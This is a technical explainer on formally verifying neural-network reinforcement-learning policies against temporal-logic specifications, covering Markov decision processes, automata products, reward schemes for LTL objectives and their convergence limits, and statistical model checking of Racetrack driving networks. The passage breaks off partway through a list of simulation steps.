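# Verifying Neural Network Policies Against Temporal Specifications

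## What is verified: the policy, its environment and the specification

In reinforcement learning, a program takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the program so that later actions earn more. In most current work the adjustable part is a neural network. Such networks play video games, drive simulated cars and steer real robots through buildings. Policy verification takes the trained network, a description of the environment in which it will act, and a written requirement on its behaviour, and searches for a proof that the behaviour meets the requirement or a run that breaks it. Requirements such as "never collide" or "keep returning to the charger" are temporal, meaning that they concern whole sequences of events. The tools come mostly from control theory and from formal methods, the part of computer science that proves programs and circuits correct.

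### A robot on a slippery grid

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) defines it as a tuple $(S, \bar{s}, A, \delta, AP, L)$. Here $S$ is a finite set of states, $\bar{s}$ is the initial state and $A$ is a finite set of actions. The function $\delta$ gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and each action available there. $AP$ is a list of facts, and the labelling $L$ gives the facts from that list that hold in each state.

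In *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska and Parker work through an example of a robot moving between six squares, which is small enough to check by hand. With the paper's labels renamed, the top row has the start, a hole and a goal square, and the bottom row has a second goal square, an empty passage and a charger. The floor is slippery, so a move can fail or carry the robot somewhere else.

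| Square | Action | Where the robot ends up |
|---|---|---|
| Start | east | hole 0.6, start 0.4 |
| Start | south | lower goal 0.8, hole 0.1, passage 0.1 |
| Hole | east | upper goal 1 |
| Hole | south | passage 0.5, upper goal 0.5 |
| Passage | east | charger 1 |
| Passage | west | lower goal 0.6, passage 0.4 |
| Charger | west | passage 1 |
| Charger | north | upper goal 0.9, charger 0.1 |

The robot stops permanently when it reaches either goal square. It can leave the hole, but its first visit there violates a requirement to avoid the hole.

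A policy is the rule that picks the action (model-checking papers usually call it a strategy). In general a policy may consult the whole history and may choose at random. One that looks only at the current state is memoryless, and a plain feed-forward network that receives the current state is of this kind. Three memoryless policies are enough to show most of what can go right and wrong on the grid:

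- The quickest-route policy goes south from the start, east out of the hole, west from the passage and north from the charger.
- The shuttle policy makes the same choices at the start and in the hole, but goes east from the passage and west from the charger, so in that corner it moves back and forth forever.
- The eastward policy pushes east from the start until the move succeeds, goes south out of the hole, and then shuttles as well.

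Once a policy makes every choice, only chance remains. The result is the induced Markov chain, whose transition probabilities are

$$P_\pi(s,s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,\delta(s,a)(s').$$

Probabilistic model checking has classically addressed the harder problem of whether a property holds under all policies of an MDP. A trained network fixes the policy, which leaves only one Markov chain to check. This is trivial for six squares, but the chain for a realistic network is far too large to write down or has a continuum of states.

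A value function scores states by the reward that should follow from them. Suppose each move costs 1 until the robot reaches a goal. The best achievable value then satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big[-1 + \sum_{s'} \delta(s,a)(s')\,V(s')\Big],$$

with $V = 0$ at the goals. The solution is $-1$ at the hole, $-10/9$ at the charger, $-5/3$ at the passage and $-19/15$ at the start, and the quickest-route policy attains it. The hole scores better than the passage, because the reward counted moves and nothing else. A high value is a statement about the reward somebody chose, and safety comes into it only if that person put it there.

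### Three requirements

Linear temporal logic (LTL) adds operators for time to ordinary "and", "or" and "not". $G$ means always, $F$ means eventually, and $a\ U\ b$ means that $b$ eventually happens and $a$ holds until then. A superscript such as $\le 10$ limits the number of steps. An LTL formula is true or false of a single infinite run. Here are three for the robot:

- Bounded safety, "stay out of the hole for ten steps": $G^{\le 10}\,\neg hole$.
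- Reach-avoid, "get to a goal without first entering the hole": $\neg hole\ U\ goal$.
- Recurrence, "visit the charger infinitely often": $G\,F\,charger$. Read from the inside: at every moment, a visit to the charger still lies ahead.

On a slippery floor, hardly any interesting formula holds on every run, so probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) has an operator for the probability that a run satisfies a formula. For example, $P_{\ge 0.9}[\neg hole\ U\ goal]$ is true at a state if runs from there reach a goal without first entering a hole with probability at least 0.9. PCTL requires a probability operator directly in front of each temporal operator, so $G\,F$ is not allowed without one between $G$ and $F$. The property language of PRISM, a widely used model checker, allows any LTL formula inside the $P$.

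These are the probabilities from the start square, worked out from the transition table:

| Policy | No hole for ten steps | Goal before hole | Charger infinitely often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quickest route | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Shuttle | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Eastward | about 0.0001 | 0 | 0.5 |

No policy does well in every column. The quickest-route policy is optimal for its reward but cannot satisfy the charger requirement. The eastward policy is the best one for reaching the charger, but it gets there only through the hole. A claim that a policy has been verified is therefore incomplete unless it states the formula.

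### From a formula to squares and modes

The charger formula concerns infinite runs, which nobody can inspect in full. The standard solution is an automaton, a small machine that follows the run one state at a time and stores only what is needed to determine whether the run satisfies the formula. The automaton for the combined requirement $(G\,\neg hole) \wedge (G\,F\,charger)$ needs three modes: *waiting*, *charging* and *failed*. Entering the hole switches it permanently to *failed*. Otherwise, entering the charger switches it to *charging*, and entering any other square switches it to *waiting*. A run satisfies the formula exactly when the automaton is in *charging* infinitely often. An automaton with this kind of acceptance rule is called a Büchi automaton. Every LTL formula can be translated into an automaton over infinite sequences, as Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) note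 in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*. Such automata can also express requirements that LTL cannot.

Pairing each square with a mode gives a new MDP, the product, in which robot and automaton move together. The mode is needed because the square alone can be ambiguous. For example, a robot on the upper goal may have come through the hole or from the charger, and only the mode distinguishes the two. Under the shuttle policy, there are three possible outcomes. With probability 0.8 the robot stays at (lower goal, *waiting*) forever. With probability 0.1 it falls in the hole and ends at (upper goal, *failed*). With the remaining 0.1 it alternates between (passage, *waiting*) and (charger, *charging*), which is the only outcome that satisfies the formula. The probability that an infinite run satisfies the formula is therefore the probability of reaching this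 loop, 0.1. Kwiatkowska and Parker compute the same figure as the maximum over all policies.

Model checkers search the product for end components, which are sets of pairs in which some policy can keep the run forever. They then select the end components that meet the acceptance condition and compute the probability of reaching them. According to Kwiatkowska and colleagues, the complexity is polynomial in the size of the MDP but can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

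The product also affects what a network must receive as input. In their survey, Manganaris and colleagues describe a robot that has to visit two offices infinitely often. A deterministic policy that receives only the robot's position always turns the same way halfway down the straight corridor between the offices, so it never alternates between them. If the policy also receives the automaton's mode, it can turn toward the office that comes next. They call the mode the minimal memory for such a task.

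### What changes when a network replaces the table

On six squares a learner can store everything in a table, with one number $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action, and take the action with the highest number. Changing one entry leaves the rest alone. A network computes $Q(s,a;w)$ from a shared vector of weights $w$ instead. If training finds an error $e$ at the pair $(s,a)$, it moves the weights by $\alpha\, e\, \nabla_w Q(s,a;w)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. To first order, the value of any other pair $(s',a')$ then shifts by

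$$\alpha\, e\; \nabla_w Q(s',a';w) \cdot \nabla_w Q(s,a;w).$$

In a table that product is zero, since each entry has its own parameter. In a network it usually isn't.

Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh explain that networks are used because many states may never be visited in training, and the learner has to generalise to them. However, a network outputs an action for every input, including inputs unlike anything in its training data, and the output does not show whether the action is well practised or extrapolated. Lecture notes by Kang similarly describe this kind of learning as potentially more powerful but also harder to manage and understand.

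Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the size of the side effects in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*. They trained DQN, a standard algorithm that learns action values with a network, on Atari games and counted the states in which the preferred action changed after a single weight update. It changed in around 10% of states, and still in about 5% late in training, when performance was flat. They had also asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Classical table-based methods on toy grids accumulated roughly one change per state over all of learning. A follow-up, *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), traces how unintended changes in values and in actions reinforce each other at states outside the current training batch.

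Many of these switches may reduce reward only slightly, since churn is greater where the competing actions have close values. But one bad choice in one state can violate a safety property. Churn also means that a success rate averaged over the last stretch of training describes many slightly different policies, whereas verification needs a single frozen set of weights.

### Four questions to put to any guarantee

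Manganaris and colleagues reduce the many verification methods to one template: for all initial states in some set, a given controller in a given environment produces only runs that satisfy the specification. Most of what can mislead a reader is in how a paper defines the initial states, controller, environment and specification.

A guarantee about a policy depends on the assumed model of its environment. The eastward policy reaches the charger with probability 0.5 because a southward move out of the hole succeeds half the time. Kwiatkowska and Parker let that chance vary between $0.5-\Delta$ and $0.5+\Delta$ and consider the worst case. The guaranteed probability for this policy then falls to $0.5-\Delta$, although the policy itself is unchanged, and once $\Delta$ exceeds 7/18, a policy that starts by going south gives a better guarantee. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark had raised this concern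 in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They contrasted ordinary software, whose correctness refers to a fixed and known machine model, with AI systems, whose designers know the environment at best partially. A verification theorem, they wrote, has the form "if the environment satisfies these assumptions, then the behaviour satisfies these requirements", and it gives no protection where the assumptions are false.

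The eastward policy's probability of avoiding the hole depends on the time horizon. It is 0.4 for one step, 0.064 for three steps and 0 over unbounded time. A bound for ten steps does not cover the eleventh unless a further argument extends it.

A verification result depends on the starting state, even for the same policy on the same grid. Starting in the passage, the shuttle policy has probability 1 of visiting the charger infinitely often and never entering the hole. The probability is 0.1 if it starts at the start square.

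*Certain or statistical?* The probabilities in the table are calculated directly from the model. A statistical method would instead simulate the shuttle policy, say, a thousand times, find the charger loop in about a hundred runs, and report a confidence interval. "Certain" describes the proof, so a method can be certain that a policy fails with probability 0.1 in its model. A method is sound if it returns "verified" only when the policy meets the specification in the model it was given.

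### One decision or the closed loop

A paper may also verify a network without an environment. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, July 2026) classifies methods by whether they are formal or probabilistic, how strong their guarantees are, and whether they are step-wise or multi-step. The distinction between step-wise and multi-step methods is the one to settle first.

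Step-wise verification examines a single decision. Given the network $f$, a set $X$ of inputs and a set $Y$ of unsafe outputs, the task is to determine whether some $x$ in $X$ gives $f(x)$ in $Y$. The survey's example is a robot with an obstacle straight ahead and the actions forward, left and right. $X$ contains every sensor reading within a noise bound of the nominal one, and the unsafe outputs are those that rank forward highest. An exact solver either finds such a reading or proves that none exists, but the problem is NP-hard and the worst-case computation grows exponentially with the size of the network. A faster method propagates bounds through the layers to compute an over-approximation, which is a set containing every output the network can produce on $X$ and possibly some that it can't. If that set doesn't overlap $Y$, the decision is safe. If it lies wholly inside $Y$, every input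 in $X$ is a violation (the survey's formal definition mentions only this case). If it partly overlaps $Y$, the result is inconclusive, and the usual remedy is to split $X$ into smaller pieces and try again.

On the grid, a step-wise check might prove that the network never outputs "east" at the start, whatever the sensor noise. The quickest-route policy passes this check, but its robot still lands in the hole one time in ten because it sometimes slips on the way south. A step-wise check could also fail this policy for a bad choice at the charger, which would make no difference because the robot never gets there from the start square.

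Multi-step verification checks the policy and environment together as a closed loop. For collision avoidance, the requirement is that from every initial state in a set $X_0$, the state $s_t$ is safe at every time $t \ge 0$. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors compound. Proving the multi-step property requires a model of the dynamics, and most existing methods assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated. The proof also takes much more computation, and tools for it are less developed. Only three entries in the survey's table of methods are multi-step, no standard benchmark for them exists, and the survey's own speed comparisons test how single decisions respond to sensor noise.

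## Training a network on a logical objective: which convergence guarantees are lost

Proving a multi-step property of a finished network is hard, so an obvious alternative is to turn the formula into a reward and train a learner to maximise it. For small finite environments, theorems show that with a suitable reward and enough experience, the learner arrives at a policy that satisfies the formula with the highest possible probability. Researchers now train neural networks on similar rewards, often with very good results, but the theorems do not cover networks. Even for a learner that stores its values in a table, they hold only close to a limit that makes learning slow.

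### A rover in Melas Chasma

Hasanbeig, Kroening and Abate (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logics*, trained networks on LTL tasks in environments with continuous states and actions. In one of them a simulated rover crosses a satellite image of Melas Chasma, a region of Mars with signs of possible water. The policy picks a direction, and the rover moves that way by a random distance of up to 2 km. It has to visit one of the lower-risk water sites, then one of the riskier ones, and never enter unsafe terrain:

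$$F(t_1 \wedge F\,t_2) \wedge G\,\neg u.$$

The formula becomes an automaton with four modes, and the rover and automaton together form a product, as on the slippery grid. The program just tracks the current mode as the rover moves, without ever building the full product.

The automaton is a limit-deterministic Büchi automaton, which may guess before its behaviour becomes deterministic. In another experiment, a cart balances a pole while moving along a track, and the formula $FG\,yellow \vee FG\,green$ requires the cart to settle permanently in one of two zones. No finite history shows that a stay is permanent, so the automaton has to guess when the permanent stay begins. This guess becomes an extra action for the policy. A wrong guess leads to a sink, a group of modes from which the run can no longer satisfy the formula.

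The reward depends on the mode that the automaton enters:

$$R = \begin{cases} r_p > 0 & \text{if the new mode is in the accepting frontier,}\\ r_n < 0 & \text{if the new mode is in a sink,}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The frontier is a list of the accepting sets that the run has not yet visited in the current round. Suppose an automaton has one accepting set for the yellow zone and one for the green. A visit to yellow earns $r_p$ and removes yellow from the list, so the next reward can come only from green. After that, yellow can earn the reward again. Since the frontier is a record of past visits, the reward is a function of the product state only if the automaton's mode already contains that record.

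The learning algorithm, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), trains two networks side by side. The actor is the policy and outputs an action. The critic estimates the value of that action, and training adjusts the actor toward actions with higher estimates. Hasanbeig and colleagues use a separate actor and critic for every mode, each pair with its own store of past experience. When an action takes the rover from $s$ to $s'$ and the automaton from mode $q$ to $q'$, the critic for $q$ moves toward the target

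$$y = R + \gamma\, Q_{q'}\big(s', \mu_{q'}(s')\big),$$

where $\mu_{q'}$ is the actor for the new mode and $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. (Slowly updated copies of the networks supply the target.) At the first water site, the critic for the first leg of the journey thus learns from the critic for the second leg, and value spreads backward through the task.

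| Task | Network pairs | Training | Tests | Success | Success of plain DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: settle in one zone | 3 | 10,000 episodes, 57 minutes | 200 runs | 100% | 100% |
| Cart-pole: visit both zones infinitely often, stay safe | 3 | 10,000 episodes, 57 minutes | 200 runs | 100% | 0% |
| Melas Chasma | 4 | 10,000 episodes, 5 hours | 18,202 landing positions | 98.8% | 21.4% |
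| Victoria crater: 12 checkpoints in order, stay safe | 13 | 17,000 episodes, 2 days | 200 runs | 100% | 0% |

Plain DDPG fails at the second cart-pole task because its policy does not receive the mode, which is also why the robot between two offices fails. In the crater task, the baseline has the same problem, and it also earns a reward only after visiting all twelve checkpoints in order, which an untrained rover will hardly ever do.

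These are strong training results, but as evidence about the closed loop they are only averages over test runs. In Melas Chasma, a 98.8% success rate means the rover failed from about 220 landing positions. Its steps have random length, so even where it succeeded, the next attempt from the same position may fail. Two hundred successes out of 200 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure probability of about 1.5%. The second cart-pole formula also concerns infinite runs, whereas every test run stops, and the paper does not state how many times a run had to cross between the zones to count as a success.

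The terms used in this literature can suggest more than that. *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Lim, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2019), which presents an earlier version of the method, defines a policy as satisfying a formula if the probability of satisfaction is greater than zero. *Continuous Motion Planning with Temporal Logic Specifications using Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2020) uses the same definition. The shuttle policy on the slippery grid, which ends up in the charger loop one time in ten, satisfies its formula in this sense. On the web page for the Oxford group's software, *Logically-Constrained Reinforcement Learning (LCRL)*, the developers describe the resulting policies as "certified with respect to the LTL property". They add that the software calculates the probability of satisfaction when the state space is finite,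 which the rover's is not.

### What one visit is worth

A theorem in the 2020 paper states that the policy with the highest expected return on the product also has the highest probability of satisfying the formula. The proof starts from the fact that a satisfying run collects infinitely many positive rewards, and infers that a policy with a higher probability of satisfaction must have a higher expected return. Hasanbeig and colleagues make this inference conditional on the discount factor being "tuned".

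With ordinary discounting the inference can fail. Consider a formula that requires visiting an accepting state infinitely often, and two policies:

- Policy A satisfies the formula with probability 0.9, and then visits the accepting state at every step. Otherwise it never visits it.
- Policy B satisfies the formula with certainty, but visits the accepting state only at steps 0, 20, 40 and so on.

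B is the better policy. But with reward 1 per visit and discount 0.99, A has value $0.9/(1-0.99) = 90$ and B has value $1/(1-0.99^{20})$, about 5.5, so a learner that maximises this reward perfectly will choose A. This happens because the discounted sum mostly measures how frequent the visits are in the near future, while the LTL objective depends on whether they go on forever.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, built a four-cell grid with this defect. One action in the first cell guarantees that the formula is satisfied, and another satisfies it only with some probability. Whenever that probability is above 1/2, rewarding accepting visits makes the risky action optimal. They also found a fault in a scheme that Sadigh and colleagues proposed in 2014, which used Rabin automata. The acceptance condition of a Rabin automaton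 is a list of alternatives, and the scheme based its rewards on one alternative at a time. In a second four-cell grid, the formula allows a robot to settle in either of two good cells and forbids another cell. One move from the start always lands in a good cell, and the robot can stay there, so it can satisfy the formula with certainty. A reward tied to only one of the good cells makes the robot leave the other and risk entering the forbidden cell. If both outcomes of a move are equally likely, the robot then succeeds with probability 2/3.

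### Two rewards that come with theorems

Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, correct for frequency by using two discount factors. An accepting state pays $1-\gamma_B$ and discounts everything after it by $\gamma_B$. Any other state pays nothing and discounts by $\gamma$, which is much closer to 1, so waiting costs little. In full, the return of a run $s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$ is

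$$G = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} R(s_i) \prod_{j=0}^{i-1} \Gamma(s_j), \qquad (R,\Gamma) = \begin{cases} (1-\gamma_B,\ \gamma_B) & \text{at accepting states,}\\ (0,\ \gamma) & \text{elsewhere.}\end{cases}$$

Their theorem covers any finite MDP and any fixed memoryless policy on the product. As both discounts approach 1 and $(1-\gamma)/(1-\gamma_B)$ approaches 0, the value of each state approaches the probability of visiting accepting states infinitely often from there. A corollary gives a threshold below 1 such that, for every larger $\gamma$, a policy that maximises the return also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. Q-learning, the standard table-based algorithm, converges to the optimal values for these rewards without estimating the transition probabilities.

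Set $\gamma_B = 0.99$ and write $g$ for the other discount. Policy A then scores 0.9, exactly its probability of success. Policy B collects 0.01, waits 19 steps and starts again, so its score $v$ satisfies $v = 0.01 + 0.99\,g^{19} v$, which gives

$$v = \frac{0.01}{1 - 0.99\,g^{19}}.$$

At $g = 0.999$ this is about 0.35, and the reward still ranks A above B. At $g = 0.99999$ it is about 0.98, and B ranks higher. The two policies tie near $g = 0.99994$, which is the corollary's threshold for this pair. The threshold depends on B's 20-step cycle, which a learner in an unknown environment does not know in advance.

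Both discounts must approach 1 because a run may visit accepting states for a while and then stop. A run that makes only $b$ visits has a return of at most $1-\gamma_B^b$. With $\gamma_B = 0.99$, a policy that always makes 50 quick visits and then gets stuck has a return of about 0.39 but no chance of satisfying the formula.

Hahn and colleagues use a different construction without a discount. They add a final state to the product and redirect every accepting transition there with probability $1-\zeta$. The learner's only goal is to reach this state. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches it with probability 1, however rare those transitions are, so A scores 0.9 and B scores 1 for every $\zeta$ below 1.

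| Reward scheme | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 per visit, discount 0.99 | 90 | 5.5 |
| Two discounts, $g = 0.999$ | 0.90 | 0.35 |
| Two discounts, $g = 0.99999$ | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Final state, any $\zeta$ | 0.90 | 1 |
| True probability | 0.90 | 1 |

Temporary visits still inflate the score. If $a$ is the true probability of satisfaction under a policy and $f$ is the expected number of accepting transitions before the run enters its final loop, the score $p(\zeta)$ satisfies

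$$a \le p(\zeta) \le a + (1-\zeta)\,f.$$

A finite MDP has only finitely many memoryless deterministic policies, so there is a positive gap $\delta$ between the best policy and the next best, and $f$ has a largest value $f_{\max}$. Once $(1-\zeta)f_{\max} < \delta$, the inflation is too small to change which policy ranks first, so the policy with the highest score is the best one. If some policy can satisfy the formula with certainty, the highest-scoring policy is the best one for every $\zeta$.

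Even that exemption helps little in practice. One of their test models has 41 states and a single decision between two chains. The first chain is full of accepting transitions but ends in a loop without any, and the second has none until it reaches an accepting loop. Choosing the second chain satisfies the formula with probability 1, so in theory any $\zeta$ works. But at small $\zeta$, a run along the first chain nearly always jumps to the final state before the chain ends. After 20,000 episodes, Q-learning assigned the two choices equal values, and the resulting policy mixed them evenly and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. The learned value of the first chain fell to its true value of 0 only at $\zeta = 0.9999$.

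The two-discount scheme has the same difficulty when $g$ is close to 1. At $g = 0.99999$ the natural time scale, $1/(1-g)$, is 100,000 steps, but in their first case study Bozkurt and colleagues ended each episode after 100. Within 100 steps, policy A collects 0.57 on average and policy B about 0.05. The learner can discover that B is better only by bootstrapping, which means updating its estimates from other estimates until the value of the distant future reaches earlier states. This succeeded with a table of 80 product states and 100,000 episodes. Bozkurt and colleagues also point out that without any discounting, Q-learning may never lower its estimates if they all start at 1, because states that lead to one another can all keep the value 1 and still satisfy the update rule.

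Another advantage of a table is that the learned policy can be checked after training. Hahn and colleagues did this even though the convergence theorem covered their training. Their software passed the learned policies to a probabilistic model checker with full access to the MDP, and the checker confirmed the probabilities on all 21 test models. The largest of these had 122 states before the product with the automaton.

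### What the network takes away

Q-learning converges if the states and actions are finite, the learner tries every action in every state infinitely often, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and each update changes one entry of the table. The rover's position is continuous, so it may never visit the same state twice. Its critic is a network, so each update also shifts the values of other states. Hasanbeig and colleagues note that updating such a critic directly is "prone to divergence". The slowly updated copies in DDPG make learning more stable but don't guarantee convergence to the optimal values.

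The discount thresholds are also lost on a continuous state space. Bozkurt and colleagues and Hahn and colleagues both derive theirs from the smallest difference in success probability between finitely many policies, and both need every policy's expected waiting times to be finite. A continuous state space allows infinitely many policies, whose success probabilities can be arbitrarily close together and whose waiting times can grow without limit, so there may be no discount below 1 that ranks them all correctly.

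The theorem in the rover paper is meant for continuous spaces, where Hasanbeig and colleagues acknowledge that the usual argument about end components is unavailable. As an example of a tuned discount, they suggest a factor $\eta < 1$ after each reward and 1 otherwise. If returns are scaled so that endless rewards are worth 1, A again scores 0.9 and B scores 1, which solves the frequency problem but not the problem of temporary visits. At $\eta = 0.99$, a policy that earns 50 rewards and then gets stuck in a corner scores 0.39, more than one that satisfies the formula with probability 0.3 and otherwise earns nothing. The penalty $r_n$ may not help, because a stuck robot is not necessarily in a sink of the automaton. In a finite MDP, a large enough $\eta$ would put these two policies in the right order, but the proof gives no argument that a single $\eta$ would order all policies correctly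 in a continuous MDP.

Even if the reward is faithful, the theorem describes the policy with the highest return, while DDPG returns whatever policy its gradient steps reach. Hasanbeig and colleagues write that quantifying how far this policy falls short of the optimum is outside the scope of their work. The shortfall could matter a great deal, because a faithful reward gives good and useless actions almost the same value. Suppose a robot can either go to an accepting state and stay there or wait where it is, under the two-discount reward with $g = 0.99999$. Going is worth $g$, and waiting one step before going is worth $g^2$, a difference of about 0.00001. If the critic's errors exceed that, the policy may choose to wait, and since the state has not changed, it will wait again at every later step. The critic's estimate of the policy's value would then be nearly 1, even though the policy satisfies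 the formula with probability 0.

More generally, if all of a critic's values are within $e$ of the optimal ones, a standard bound puts the value of the policy that always takes the top-rated action within $2e/(1-g)$ of the optimum. For a discount of $g = 0.99999$ and $e = 0.00001$, the bound is 2, which guarantees nothing because every value lies between 0 and 1. A discount near 1 also makes close values common, which encourages policy churn. In the undiscounted scheme, going and waiting tie exactly, so Hahn and colleagues let their software choose at random among all top-rated actions. This works with a table, where the software can recognise ties, but a network's outputs will practically never be exactly equal.

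### A transition too rare to notice

The tabular theorems guarantee the right policy in the long run. It would be more useful to know how many steps the learner needs before its policy is probably good enough. A learner is called probably approximately correct (PAC) if, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$ and failure chance $\delta$, it returns, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose probability of satisfying the specification is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible. The number of steps it needs may depend on $\varepsilon$, $\delta$ and the size of the MDP, but not on the transition probabilities, since the learner does not know them.

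No PAC learner exists for most of LTL. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2022) proves that PAC learning is possible only for formulas that can be decided within a fixed number of initial steps, such as "stay out of the hole for ten steps". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that it is impossible for safety requirements with no time limit. Such proofs rely on a transition so unlikely that the learner doesn't see it.

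A small version has one safe square, one hole and two actions, left and right. In the first world, each step left drops the robot into the hole with probability $p$, while going right is harmless because a wall keeps the robot in place. In the second world, the effects of the two actions are swapped. The formula is $G\,\neg hole$, and in either world the robot can satisfy it with certainty by always choosing the harmless action. Suppose a learner stops after $N$ steps, and we choose $p = 1/(10N)$. With probability at least 0.9, the robot has not fallen by then. In that case, the data from the two worlds are identical, so the learner cannot tell which world it is in.

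Any policy the learning algorithm returns will do badly in at least one of the two worlds. To stay safe forever, the robot must go left only finitely often in the first world and right only finitely often in the second. No infinite run does both, so the policy's two probabilities of success add up to at most 1, and at least one of them is 1/2 or less. More data would not help, because for any larger $N$, a small enough $p$ gives the same result.

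The argument depends on the infinite horizon. For a million steps of training, $p$ is one in ten million. Over ten steps, that adds at most one in a million to the chance of falling, so failing to notice it makes little difference to a learner with a ten-step requirement. Over unlimited time, the same $p$ makes a fall certain. Discounting has a similar effect to a deadline, which is why ordinary discounted reinforcement learning has PAC algorithms.

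Any discount chosen in advance can also fail when events are rare enough. If policy B returned to the accepting state every $n$ steps instead of every 20, its score would be $0.01/(1-0.99\,g^{n-1})$, which approaches 0.01 as $n$ grows, for any fixed $g$ below 1. Alur and colleagues prove more generally that certain translations from LTL to rewards cannot preserve the optimal policies in every MDP. These results are consistent with the convergence theorems. Each finite MDP has its own discount threshold, but computing it requires the transition probabilities, which the learner was not supposed to need.

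Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi replied with *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-regular Objectives in MDPs* (2023), which recovers a PAC guarantee by adding a parameter, the $\varepsilon$-recurrence time. This parameter measures how quickly a policy's behaviour settles into the pattern that decides whether the formula holds. Their algorithm estimates a model of the MDP from samples, and the number of samples it needs is polynomial in the recurrence time and the other parameters. In the two-world example, the recurrence time is on the order of $1/p$, because the effect of the dangerous action takes about that long to appear. Limiting the recurrence time therefore rules out the arbitrarily small $p$ on which the impossibility argument depends.

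This makes LTL usable as a training objective only if someone can bound the recurrence time beforehand. An engineer may well know that a robot patrolling a building takes minutes to complete each round, but nobody has such knowledge about failures that have never been observed, which matter most for safety. The guarantee also does not extend to a policy like the rover's, because the algorithm works on finite MDPs with an explicitly estimated model.

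### One network for many formulas

Wang and colleagues pointed out early on that training a separate network for every mode takes a lot of computation when formulas are long. To address this, they started training episodes from randomly chosen modes, so that the policy could train on the later parts of a task before it had mastered the earlier ones. Later work trained a single policy to follow formulas that did not appear in training. The best-known example is *DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2025). Its network receives the state and a sequence of steps through the automaton that leads to acceptance. For a new formula, the program takes a suitable sequence from the new automaton.

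Jackermeier and Abate evaluate the trained policy by running it. For tasks with an end, they report its success rate and the number of steps it takes, and for tasks without an end, they report the average number of accepting visits per episode. The second measure has the same weakness as the naive reward. In test episodes of 1,000 steps, policy A from the example above would average 900 visits and policy B 50, although only B is certain to satisfy the formula. The experiments show that one network can generalise across many formulas, a considerable advance on using thirteen pairs of networks for one crater, but they do not give a proven lower bound on the probability that the trained network satisfies any particular formula.

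A more recent method does include a soundness proof, though of a different object. In *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications*, Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma (2025) observe that a formula can be correct but too coarse to learn from. In their example, an agent crossing nine rooms has to pass through a middle region that contains a trap, a state it cannot recover from. Under the formula, reaching the trap counts as progress, so the learner goes there. Their program, AutoSpec, uses sampled runs to find the step of the task where they fail, then rewrites the specification. It can shrink the region to exclude the trap, add a waypoint or open an alternative route. It then trains again and keeps the change if the estimated success rate rises above a user-set threshold.

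Ambadkar and colleagues prove that every run that satisfies the rewritten specification also satisfies the original, so a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the rewritten one would also hold for the original. AutoSpec does not provide such a bound, because it estimates success rates from sampled runs. Its specification language, SpectRL, can express only tasks that finish and are made up of reach-avoid steps, so it cannot express "keep returning to the charger". Ambadkar and colleagues cite CLAPS, a 2023 method by Žikelić and others that trains neural policies for SpectRL specifications with formal guarantees on the whole task. CLAPS learns a policy with a proof for each reach-avoid step and combines the results.

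## Racetrack: comparing training results with statistical model checking

The researchers in the previous section judged their networks by running them and counting successes. Statistical model checking does this too, but the analyst first freezes the weights, writes the environment as a formal model and the requirement as a formula, and decides how far the estimate may lie from the true probability and with what confidence. Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, applied this method to networks that drive a car in a simple grid game called Racetrack. The same five researchers added larger maps and more experiments in *Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (2022). On two of their three maps, even the network with the highest training return crashed more than half the time when it started from sizeable parts of the track.

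### The car, the road and the driver

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. The car has a position and a velocity, each a pair of integers. At every step the policy picks one of nine accelerations, which add −1, 0 or 1 to each component of the velocity. The car then moves in a straight line by its new velocity. It crashes if the line crosses a wall or leaves the grid, and wins if it reaches the goal line. The road is slippery, so an acceleration fails with probability 0.2 and the car keeps its old velocity.

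Suppose the car is heading straight for a wall at two cells per step, with two free cells left, and the policy does nothing but brake. If the first attempt fails, the car uses up both cells and can no longer stop in time. If it works, the car crashes only if the next two attempts both fail. The crash probability is

$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.2^2 = 0.232.$$

With three free cells it is about 0.078, so a policy that brakes one cell too late is three times as likely to crash.

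The driver is a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units. It receives 15 numbers, including the car's position, its velocity and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions, and it rates the nine accelerations. Gros and colleagues trained it with deep Q-learning, using a reward of 100 for the goal, a penalty of 20 to 50 for a crash, and a discount of 0.99. They found these values by trial. With larger penalties the car learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with smaller ones it learned to crash quickly. The discounted reward is thus a poor proxy for the probability of arriving safely, and they check that probability separately:

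1. The simulator places the car on a chosen cell with velocity zero.
2. It passes the current state to the frozen network and takes the acceleration that the network rates highest.
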